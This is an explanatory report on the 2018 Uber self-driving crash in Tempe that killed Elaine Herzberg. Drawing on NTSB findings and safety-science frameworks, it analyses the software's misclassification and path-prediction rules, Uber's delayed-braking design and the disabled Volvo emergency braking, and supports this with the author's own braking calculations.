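# The 2018 Uber automated-driving death in Tempe: technical, human and organizational causes

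## What happened in Tempe, and what are the three ages of safety?

On the night of Sunday, 18 March 2018, a car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a point without a crosswalk. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. A safety operator, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over when needed, sat in the driver's seat.

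The fullest public record of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when Herzberg started crossing from the median. It was 9:58 p.m., and the road was dry and lit by streetlights. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the car made no emergency stop. The operator was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about one second before the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, having slowed mostly because it was approaching a planned right turn. She died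 at the scene. The operator was unhurt.

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents in the air and on railroads, highways, waterways and pipelines. It determines a probable cause, lists contributing factors and recommends changes. It does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so being named in the probable cause is not a finding of legal liability. The board adopted its final report on Tempe on 19 November 2019, twenty months after the crash. Uber ATG gave investigators the data from all of the roughly 39 minutes that the car spent on public roads that evening, including the software's labels for the objects around it and video of both the road and the operator.

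### How the car drove itself

Uber's system could drive only on streets that the company had mapped in advance. Staff drove a car along each route manually while its sensors recorded lane markings, curbs, traffic signals and buildings. The mapped route was the starting plan for each automated trip, and the software located the car by continually comparing the map with new sensor readings. In the Tempe area, Uber limited tests to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but it did not restrict testing in the dark.

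A map cannot show other road users, so the car used three main kinds of sensor to detect them. A lidar unit on the roof measured distances in every direction by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and had a range of over 100 meters. Eight radars worked similarly with radio waves and could detect objects up to 180 meters ahead. Eleven cameras provided images, which the software also used to read road signs and traffic lights. At 44 mph a car covers about 20 meters every second, so 100 meters of lidar range gives roughly five seconds of warning.

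The software combined the readings and tracked each object it detected, calculating its speed and heading. It also classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or, if unknown, "other".

The software then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning its stored past positions, and from a typical goal for an object of that class in that place. For instance, an object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along the lane. A wrong label could therefore produce a wrong prediction even when the sensors had measured the object's position correctly.

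In the last step, motion planning, the software compared the predicted paths with the car's own intended path and changed the car's speed or steering if they crossed. Most of these changes were small and smooth. Uber ATG had written separate rules for emergencies, partly out of concern about false alarms.

Uber ATG did not expect its developmental software to handle every hazard, and it relied on the safety operator to handle the rest. Its procedures required her to monitor both the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. Any touch of the brake, accelerator or steering wheel would immediately return control to her.

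### Three ages of safety

Faulty software, an inattentive operator or a badly run test program could each help explain a crash like this. Histories of safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them, often follow the same order. According to *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), industrial safety work in the second half of the twentieth century turned from technological problems to human factors, and then to organizations and safety culture, the shared values and practices that determine how an organization handles safety. New types of accident led people to introduce new types of cause, and the paper's examples include metal fatigue for technology and workload for human factors.

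*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) made an early, forceful case for looking at organizations. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished two ways people contribute to disasters. Active failures are errors and violations by front-line staff such as pilots, train drivers and control-room crews, and they do harm immediately. Latent failures are decisions by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff that may lie dormant for a long time, until some local event exposes them.

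Reason turned to nuclear power for evidence. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had analyzed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Reason estimated that plant operators had initiated only about 8 percent of these. That figure seems to include only failures to follow procedures, not gaps in knowledge or training, so another analyst might well put the operators' share higher, though even doubling it would leave most of the causes with other people.

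Reason was writing about technologies with many layers of engineered defenses, which largely protected them against any single failure. He concluded that the greatest dangers now came from latent failures piling up in "the organizational and managerial sectors". More "engineering fixes" would not remove these failures, nor would the usual human factors remedy of fitting equipment and tasks to human abilities. He also observed that cheap computing had left many operators with little to do except monitor a machine, which was largely the job of the Volvo's operator 28 years later.

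Reason introduced the three ages of safety in 1993; the 1990 paper does not mention them. He described overlapping technical, human error and sociotechnical ages, the last concerned with how the technical and human sides of a system interact. Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden gave the scheme its other standard form in a 1998 book chapter, though later writers report its contents differently. Hollnagel (2010), in a set of lecture slides titled *Resilience Engineering*, lists the chapter's ages as technology, human factors and safety management. *Towards occupational safety and health culture*, an entry in OSHwiki, a European online encyclopedia of workplace safety, puts organizational measures second, and culture and human behavior third. Most accounts repeat Hollnagel's order, which matches Reason's.

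**The technical age** began with the Industrial Revolution. Machines were unreliable, boilers exploded and structures fell down, and people usually responded by improving the machine or its guards. Engineers also developed formal ways to search for weak components, such as fault tree analysis (1961), which works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Erik Hollnagel, the Danish professor who has done much to spread the three-age scheme, extends this age to some years after the Second World War, according to a review of one of his books in *Right Flight* (Darby, 2014).

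Hollnagel dates the start of **the human factors age** to 28 March 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident despite the engineering meant to prevent one. Accounts that follow Reason start much earlier and connect the human error age with research from the 1930s through the 1980s. The typical remedy was to redesign the control panel or workspace so that a person's mistake would do less damage. Another was to replace people with automation or hold them to strict procedures, which Hollnagel, in a passage that Darby quotes, calls the "obvious" solution of the period. A self-driving car is this kind of automation, since it is meant to eliminate human drivers' errors.

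**The organizational age** dates from the second half of the 1980s. The accidents that usually mark its start are the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, both in 1986. Hollnagel adds the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which came two years before the accident used to mark the start of the previous age, so the dates are rough. The typical remedy is a safety management system (SMS), a formal, organization-wide method of managing risk. It has four parts: safety policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the measures work) and promotion (training and communication). After the crash, the NTSB told Uber ATG to finish putting an SMS in place.

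In *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time*, ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety regulator, describes each age as adding to the concerns of the one before, so safety managers in the third age still had to attend to machines and operators. ARPANSA also includes a fourth age, one of several later extensions of the scheme.

The ages of safety describe what experts paid attention to, which can differ from what caused accidents, as Three Mile Island shows. ARPANSA quotes the presidential commission on the accident as finding "people-related problems and not equipment problems", which suits an event that opened the human factors age. But *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the same commission as finding technical failures, human error, deficient management procedures and an inadequate system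 for managing safety. The operators had poor training and contradictory procedures, and more than 100 alarms sounded at once in a control room whose design was unfit for a crisis. The commission had therefore documented organizational causes in 1979, some years before safety science entered the age that focused on them.

### Two views of AI incidents

The three ages can also be used to forecast what will cause accidents in new technologies. On the progression view, a technology's accidents are mainly technical at first, then become mainly human and organizational as the technology matures and engineers gradually remove the worst faults from its hardware and software.

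The simultaneity view is that AI incidents have technical, human and organizational causes together from the start. Operators, managers and regulators are already in place when a new AI system comes into use, so its faults combine with their mistakes.

The Tempe crash is a test of these views because the technology was so young. Uber's system was still in development, and the NTSB wrote that such a system came with "expectations of failure". It had far fewer accumulated defenses than the plants Reason had in mind in 1990. If the progression view is right, technical causes should predominate in this kind of accident. The NTSB nevertheless gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included three failings at Uber ATG, which it traced to the company's inadequate safety culture, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. That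 finding alone does not settle the question, because investigators had learned long before 2019 to look for human and organizational causes and were likely to find some in any crash. The answer depends on how much each cause contributed, which can be judged only from the details of what the software, the operator and the company did.

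## Why did the software not predict that the pedestrian would cross?

Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when it was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the impact. But until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the software predicted for her stayed outside the car's lane, so the motion-planning step detected no conflict. The software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber's rules for predicting paths worked badly when classifications changed.

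### The prediction rules

The software predicted an object's path from the object's tracking history and typical goal, but three of Uber's design rules could leave the software without one or both.

The NTSB found that when the software relabeled an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and in effect treated it as newly detected. A single lidar reading gives a position but no speed. To calculate speed, the software needed at least two readings that it attributed to the same object, so it could not combine readings from before and after a label change.

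The software treated objects labeled "other" as static. Because it had not identified what such an object was, it could not assign it a likely direction of travel. It assumed the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. This rule is reasonable for a traffic cone or a cardboard box at the roadside, but it fails to account for the movement of a person halfway across a road.

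The software did not assign a goal of crossing the street to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual reports behind the board's conclusions, it could still predict such a person's path from their observed velocity, but only while it continued to label them a pedestrian. When the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history it used for this prediction.

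### From 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact

Investigators reconstructed the sequence from sensor data that Uber played back for them. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, and Herzberg was approaching from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | First detection, with an estimate of speed |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | New object: no history, no measurable speed |
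| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Same label: a short history, plus a vehicle's usual goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left through lane | Each new label discards the history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Same label: a short history, plus a bicycle's usual goal |
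| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | New label: no history and no goal |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | New label: no history, but a goal |

The radar estimated the pedestrian's speed when it first detected her. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, but the software treated this detection as a new object with no history or known velocity, so it did not use the radar's estimate to predict her path.

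Over the next 3.7 seconds, the software alternated between two wrong predictions: that the pedestrian would stand still, and that she would turn north and travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's lane, so neither required the car to slow down.

The lost history does not fully explain the failure. The NTSB's table lists only changes, and it lists none between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software kept the "bicycle" label for a full second. In that second Herzberg walked roughly five feet sideways, from about the middle of the left lane almost to the edge of the car's lane. The software now had a usable history that showed her crossing the road, but it still predicted a path along the left lane. The most likely explanation is that the software gave more weight to the goal it had assigned to the bicycle than to the movement it observed.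 This is an inference, because the NTSB notes that path prediction used many more factors than its table records.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed back to "other", and Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her on the right, which would have been reasonable if she had been stationary, but she was walking in that direction. At 1.2 seconds, the software labeled her a bicycle again, calculated that it could no longer steer around her, and registered an emergency, which triggered a one-second delay in braking. It still predicted that she would travel up the road. Her predicted path conflicted with the car's only because she was already in front of it.

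Of the three rules, the missing crossing goal got the most publicity. Beene and Levin (2019), in the Bloomberg story *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". The NTSB had written that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. But the software could identify pedestrians, and it had a fragile way of predicting a midblock crossing. The rule about crosswalks never applied to Herzberg, because the software never labeled her a pedestrian. The rule would have mattered if the software had labeled her correctly for only a moment at a time, because it would then have had neither a history nor a goal from which to predict her path.

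The NTSB's final report is unclear about whether the pedestrian's location affected how the software classified her. In one sentence, the NTSB attributes even the missing "pedestrian" label to the absence of a crosswalk. Its later analysis treats the wrong labels, the discarded history and the missing goal as three separate reasons for the failure, which better fits the board's own description of the system.

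### What a straight line would have predicted

A much simpler method would have predicted the crossing. A constant-velocity model assumes that a person will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed:

future position = present position + velocity × time

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that the constant velocity model, though crude, could outperform the best neural networks of the time. Roboticists still use it. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a paper on steering robots among people, applies it to anyone walking in a straight line.

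The NTSB did not publish such a projection for Herzberg, so the one below is the author's estimate, based on the NTSB's road widths and positions. At the crash site the northbound road was 51 feet wide. It had two through lanes of 13.6 feet each and, on the far right, a 4-foot bicycle lane. That leaves 19.8 feet next to the median, where two left-turn lanes were beginning to form. Measured from the median curb, the left through lane ran from 19.8 to 33.4 feet, and the car's lane from 33.4 to 47 feet.

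Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact. If the car hit her in the middle of its lane, 40.2 feet from the curb, she had walked 30.2 feet in that time, a brisk pace of 5.4 feet per second, or 3.7 mph. The edge of the lane was 6.8 feet from its middle, so at that pace she entered the lane about 1.3 seconds before impact.

This calculation uses the point of impact, which no software could have had beforehand. A fair test uses only positions the car had already recorded. According to the board, Herzberg had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact, so she had covered about 9.8 feet in 1.7 seconds, or 5.8 feet per second. At that speed, she would take 2.4 seconds to walk the remaining 13.6 feet to the car's lane. She would therefore enter it 1.5 seconds before impact, which is exactly when the software detected her partly inside it. Crossing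 that lane would take her another 2.4 seconds, so she would still be in it when the car arrived.

Two recorded positions were enough to predict the conflict 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet away. That was 2.4 seconds before the software detected the pedestrian in the lane and 2.7 seconds before it registered an emergency. The positions are approximate, but an error of one foot in the starting position would move the projected lane entry by only about a quarter of a second.

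A prediction that early would not have called for hard braking. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 feet farther to get clear of the car (Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*), which takes 0.4 seconds at her walking speed. Again by the author's estimate, averaging about 4 mph less over the last 243 feet would have delayed the car by that long, enough for her to get clear if she kept walking at the same pace.

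A straight line can be the wrong prediction, because many people who step into a road stop at the edge of a lane to let a car pass. A car that braked hard for all of them would be a nuisance and perhaps a danger to the traffic behind it. Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object, so it could have included the crossing as one of them and slowed the car slightly until the pedestrian's intention became clearer.

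### Uber's changes and its simulation

Uber ATG had changed the prediction rules by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and combined them with the goals typical of the new class. It could also assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing midblock. The NTSB lists no separate change to how the software treated "other" objects, although keeping an object's earlier positions at least lets the software measure its speed and direction.

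Investigators asked Uber what difference its changes would have made in Tempe. The company simulated the crash using the recorded sensor data and a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 meters (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. The simulated car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and did not hit her.

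Uber ran this test itself, and the NTSB presents the results as Uber's statements. The test covered only one crash, which the engineers already knew in detail, so it provides little evidence of how the software would have handled other people crossing other roads. It also doesn't show which changes produced the improvement, because the September version changed more than path prediction and emergency braking. Better classification may account for much of the improvement, since the new version labeled the pedestrian correctly more than four seconds before impact, which the old version never did at any distance. A more informative simulation would have fed the original, unstable labels into the new prediction rules.

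### A model defect or a specification error?

Nothing in the car appears to have broken. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the software followed its rules. Engineers classify hazards of this kind separately. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), published four years after the crash, covers danger that comes from a system's "functional insufficiencies", which can be insufficiencies of performance or of specification. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analyzing such hazards, illustrates the first with an object detector that misses too many obstacles and the second with a car whose designers specified too little braking for a given situation.

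In the Tempe crash, a performance insufficiency would be a model defect, meaning that the software classified objects too poorly. An insufficiency of specification would be a specification error, meaning that people wrote the wrong rules and the software followed them. Either fault may do no harm until a particular circumstance exposes it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the standard's term for this circumstance, a "triggering condition". In Tempe, it was a person pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk.

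The case for a model defect starts with the software's failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian at any point, although it had more than five seconds, three kinds of sensor and a lit road. With a correct and steady label, even the old rules might have predicted the crossing from her observed velocity. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a blog post on the board's preliminary findings, took this view early on and identified the "high level problem" as a failure of perception. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) likewise attributes the accident to a perception system that was not robust enough to settle on one class. But its proposed remedy is a formal language for specifying what a perception system must do, such as how quickly and steadily it must classify an object, so that engineers can check the system against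 those requirements. On this approach, even the unstable labels are partly a matter of specification, because someone has to decide how much instability is acceptable.

The case for a specification error is that wrong labels are normal, and a safe design has to allow for them. The NTSB called object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system and said that developers should anticipate such limitations. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,118 hours of driving data released by the ride-hailing company Lyft and found that 2.1 percent of all tracked road users and objects changed class while the car was observing them. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, as many of Herzberg's were. In one case the software labeled a pedestrian as a car even though the person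 was standing right beside the vehicle, waiting to cross.

Smoothing the labels, for example by taking a majority vote over the last half second, corrected only 1 to 3 percent of the switches when Ivanovic and colleagues tried it, because most wrong labels lasted too long to be outvoted. They changed the prediction step instead. Their model receives an object's past positions and velocities together with the probability of each class at each moment, so a change in the most likely label does not erase the record of movement. It predicted paths significantly better than existing methods when the labels were uncertain. This work came three years after the crash, so Uber could not have copied it in 2018. But keeping an object's old positions after its label changes requires no new research, and Uber did it within months of Herzberg's death.

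Macrae's analysis of 48 public documents about the crash offers a way to combine the two accounts. He classes the discarded history and the missing crossing goal as "hazard masking", in which a technical feature inadvertently hides a danger. He also describes a "failure cascade", in which the wrong labels prevented the software from predicting a path, and without a predicted path the car took no early action to avoid the pedestrian. On this account, the weakness lay in the connections between the components as well as in the components themselves, because the prediction step had little protection against a mistake in the step before it.

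Both faults were probably necessary for the error. A steady, correct label might have been enough under the old rules, although the prediction stayed wrong during the second when the "bicycle" label held. Better rules might also have been enough despite the bad labels. Uber's simulation changed both, so it cannot be used to tell which change would have been enough. Even so, "specification error" is the better description of why the software failed to predict the crossing. Uber ATG had to expect wrong labels from a system still in development, and it could have let the software use recorded positions regardless of the label. The car had measured Herzberg's movement across the road, but a rule that people had written kept most of that information out of the prediction. A better classifier would have made wrong labels rarer, but the rule that made them dangerous would have remained.

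This also makes it harder to call the cause purely technical. In James Reason's terms, the rule was a latent failure, and ordinary events exposed it. The median beside the crash site had brick paving that looked like a footpath and signs telling people not to cross there, and Uber's operators regularly encountered people crossing midblock during tests.

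## Why did the car not brake?

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. That was too late for a gentle stop, but the car was still about 22 meters (73 feet) away from her and its brakes worked. Police tests at the site showed that the Volvo could slow at an average of 0.92 g, which takes about 20 mph off a car's speed every second.

The car did not brake because of two separate decisions by Uber ATG. The company wrote rules that limited how soon and how hard its own system could brake. It also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. News stories often merged the two decisions into the claim that Uber had disabled emergency braking.

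### What "disabled" meant

The confusion began with the four-page *Preliminary Report* that the NTSB released in May 2018. The board relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking maneuvers "are not enabled" under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". This referred to Uber's own system. In a different paragraph, the board noted that Volvo's collision-avoidance functions were also off in that mode, but gave no reason.

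The Associated Press story *Feds* (Krisher, 2018), published the same day, reported that the SUV did not stop "because emergency braking was disabled", which could refer to either system. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) applied Uber's explanation about erratic behavior to the Volvo brakes, which Uber had switched off for other reasons.

By the time of its final report, eighteen months later, the NTSB had a much more detailed account of both systems.

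| | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Software registers an emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Definition of an emergency | Needs braking above 6.5 m/s² | Needs braking above 7 m/s², or brakes that come on faster than 5 m/s³ |
| Hard braking by Uber's system | "Not enabled" | Suppressed for one second, then allowed only if it would prevent the collision |
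| Alert to the operator | None by design | None at first, then a sound after the one-second delay |
| Volvo's AEB | Off, no reason given | Off because of radar interference and conflicting brake commands |

Uber's system did have emergency braking, according to the final report. It could brake at up to 7 m/s² (0.71 g), which is a hard stop in everyday driving. But the rules for using it were so restrictive that describing it as "not enabled" was close to the truth.

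### Uber's rules for an emergency

The NTSB's factual report on the car's automation gives the fullest description of these rules. They worked in four steps.

1. The software calculated what it would take to prevent the collision. The situation counted as an emergency if the car would have to slow at more than 7 m/s², or if the jerk would have to exceed 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a limit on jerk is a limit on how suddenly the brakes come on.
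2. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over.
3. If the hazard was still there after one second and the operator had not intervened, the software calculated again whether it could prevent the collision without exceeding either limit. If it could, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
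4. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the collision less severe.

Taken literally, the rules left almost no room for hard braking in a real emergency. They defined an emergency as a situation in which braking within the limits could not prevent the collision. One second later the car would be much closer, so the same braking would be even less likely to work. Step 3 could lead to hard braking only if the situation had changed during that second, for example because a pedestrian had moved partly out of the way. The NTSB's examples of sudden hazards include a pedestrian who darts out from behind an obstruction. If that person then stopped in the lane, the rules would have produced an alert and a gradual slowdown.

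In Tempe, action suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car covered about 19 of its last 22 meters in that time. The software then sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Because of a small communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the slowdown had begun when the operator took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that action suppression alerted the operator as it held back the brakes, but according to the NTSB's final report, she got no alert when suppression began. Uber was therefore relying on her to take over during a second when the car gave her no sign that anything was wrong.

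### The case for waiting

Uber ATG told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that does not exist and the car brakes or swerves violently. Marc Green therefore called the delay "a feature, not a bug" on the website Visual Expert.

The concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard on a clear road may be hit from behind. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Such rear-end collisions were the fleet's most common kind of crash, but the NTSB does not report how many followed unnecessary braking.

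Production cars also braked unnecessarily. In *Reality check* (2018), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization that US auto insurers fund, described a 180-mile drive in a Tesla Model 3 with its adaptive cruise control on. The car slowed unexpectedly 12 times, seven of them coinciding with tree shadows on the road. The braking was too mild to be dangerous, but Jessica Jermakian, a research engineer at the institute, warned that unnecessary braking could cause crashes in heavy traffic, especially if it was more forceful.

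The NTSB accepted part of Uber's argument, writing that briefly suppressing a planned maneuver "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still in development. It objected mainly to combining this delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash, which together left the operator as the only real protection in an emergency.

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, disputed the reasoning about false alarms. In *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, he argued that false alarms become rare at very short range, so even a system that ignores doubtful hazards farther away should brake hard for one that is very close.

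The Tempe data support him. By the time the software registered an emergency, the lidar had been detecting Herzberg for four seconds. The software's data left it unclear what she was and where she was going, but gave little reason to doubt that something solid was there. Waiting a second makes sense when an object appears in one sensor reading and may be gone in the next, but it was much less useful for an object the car had been tracking from about 100 meters away.

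The system waited one second in every emergency, whether the hazard was real or not, as a reader pointed out in a discussion under *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, another post on Templeton's blog. The delay did not mean that the software had treated Herzberg as a false alarm.

### How much could braking have achieved?

The NTSB did not publish an estimate of how fast the car would have hit Herzberg if it had braked at 1.2 seconds. The figures in this part are the author's own and assume that the brakes respond without delay.

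The car's recorded speed was 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) at 1.2 seconds before impact, 40.5 mph at 0.2 seconds and 39 mph at the end. Averaging these speeds over the time between them gives a remaining distance of 22.3 meters. Two formulas are enough for the rest. At a constant deceleration *a*, the speed *v* after a distance *d* is given by:

v² = v₀² − 2ad

where v₀ is the starting speed. While the brakes are still coming on at a constant jerk *j*, the speed and distance after a time *t* are:

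v = v₀ − ½jt²  and  d = v₀t − ⅙jt³

With the 5 m/s³ limit, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². The car would reach Herzberg before then, in 1.23 seconds, at a speed of 19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.23² = 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph.

With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, deceleration reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. In that time the car covers 6.6 meters and slows to 18.1 m/s. Over the remaining 15.7 meters it slows to √(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7) = 10.4 m/s, or about 23 mph.

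With instant full braking at 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², the car would have stopped from 19.3 m/s in 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9.0) = 20.7 meters, about 1.6 meters short of the pedestrian.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 18 mph |
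| 0.92 g at once | Stops just short |

The calculations leave out that the car was already slowing a little for its planned turn. Counting that would lower the 35 mph figure to about 31 and the 23 mph figure to about 22. The last row is the least reliable because real brakes take a moment to respond. A delay of less than a tenth of a second would use up the 1.6-meter margin, and with a delay of 0.2 seconds the car would reach Herzberg's position at about 14 mph.

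Herzberg needed only about 0.4 seconds more to walk clear of the car. Full braking, even after a 0.2-second delay, would have made the car arrive slightly more than 0.4 seconds later, so it would probably have missed her. With the 20 m/s³ limit, it would have arrived only a quarter of a second later and would probably still have hit her, but with little more than a third of the energy of the actual impact.

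Uber's rules might each have looked tolerable separately, but together they kept a car with good brakes from using them. Removing only action suppression, the best-known rule, would have changed very little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed to slow at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time, which was over the limit. The software would have gone straight to the last step of its rules, and the operator would have heard the alert one second earlier. Only allowing the car to brake to soften a crash would have achieved even less, because the braking would have started just 0.2 seconds before impact. Changing both rules but keeping the old jerk limit would still have left an impact at 31 to 35 mph.

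### The Volvo system that was switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's City Safety system, which could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It included a forward collision warning, which alerted the driver, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which braked if the driver did not react. All of Volvo's driver assistance functions worked normally when a person drove the test car but switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo had given Uber ATG the access it needed to set this up.

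Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible, for two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the car's brake module to prioritize one command if both systems tried to brake at once.

These engineering problems were real, but they did not apply equally to every part of City Safety. Eight days after the crash, Templeton suggested in *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* (Robohub, 2018) that a test car should, where possible, keep a system like Volvo's running just to sound warnings for the safety operator. Such a system could not send conflicting brake commands, though it would still have needed a solution to the radar interference.

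Templeton argued more broadly that backup systems should be independent. Uber's emergency rules relied on the object tracking and path prediction that had already failed, so they could not take effect until that software detected the danger. Volvo's system had its own radar, camera and method of recognizing pedestrians. It could have failed too, but probably not for the same reasons or at the same moment.

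Volvo simulated how City Safety would have performed in Tempe. Its engineers used the car's video to create 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, with slightly different walking speeds and crossing angles. In each version she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety detected her as a collision risk at 50 meters, sounded its warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

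Volvo's AEB would have begun to act only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore came from Uber's system waiting at that point, when Volvo's would have braked immediately. Volvo's system would also have sounded its warning 2.3 seconds before the alert that the operator actually heard.

Volvo had an interest in a good result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The results also exceed the system's stated limits. According to the NTSB, City Safety could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and an impact below 10 mph would require a reduction of at least 33 mph. The NTSB does not explain the discrepancy. The simulation is best read as an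 estimate of what the system could do in ideal conditions.

Track tests provide evidence that does not depend on Volvo's assumptions. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 traveling at the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. According to IIHS, the test took place in the dark. In other tests at lower speeds, IIHS found an XC90 "extremely capable" of avoiding pedestrians at 35 mph, and the European safety program Euro NCAP found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult crossing the road at up to 37 mph.

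David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, concluded in August 2018 that the Volvo system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". The NTSB later wrote that it "might have". The NTSB's caution is appropriate for complete avoidance, because the evidence for that comes mainly from Volvo's own simulation. Zuby's confidence is easier to justify for mitigation, because the simulation and the Thatcham test both indicate that the car would at least have slowed considerably. The NTSB also said that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it had replaced.

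### What Uber changed

Uber ATG had removed action suppression by the time it returned to public roads in December 2018. It did so in stages, first shortening the delay and checking the effects. The revised system braked in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the severity of the crash. Uber had also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The NTSB mentions no change to the 7 m/s² limit on braking itself, and the 23 mph estimate above assumes that it stayed the same.

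Volvo's collision warning and AEB now stayed on during automated driving. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and had worked with Volvo on rules for which system took priority when both tried to brake. In nine months, the two companies had solved the problems they had given as reasons for switching the system off. The conflict could therefore be resolved, though doing so may not have been easy before the crash, when Uber had a full test program to run. According to the NTSB, Uber had been planning some of its technical changes before Herzberg died, but the board does not say which ones.

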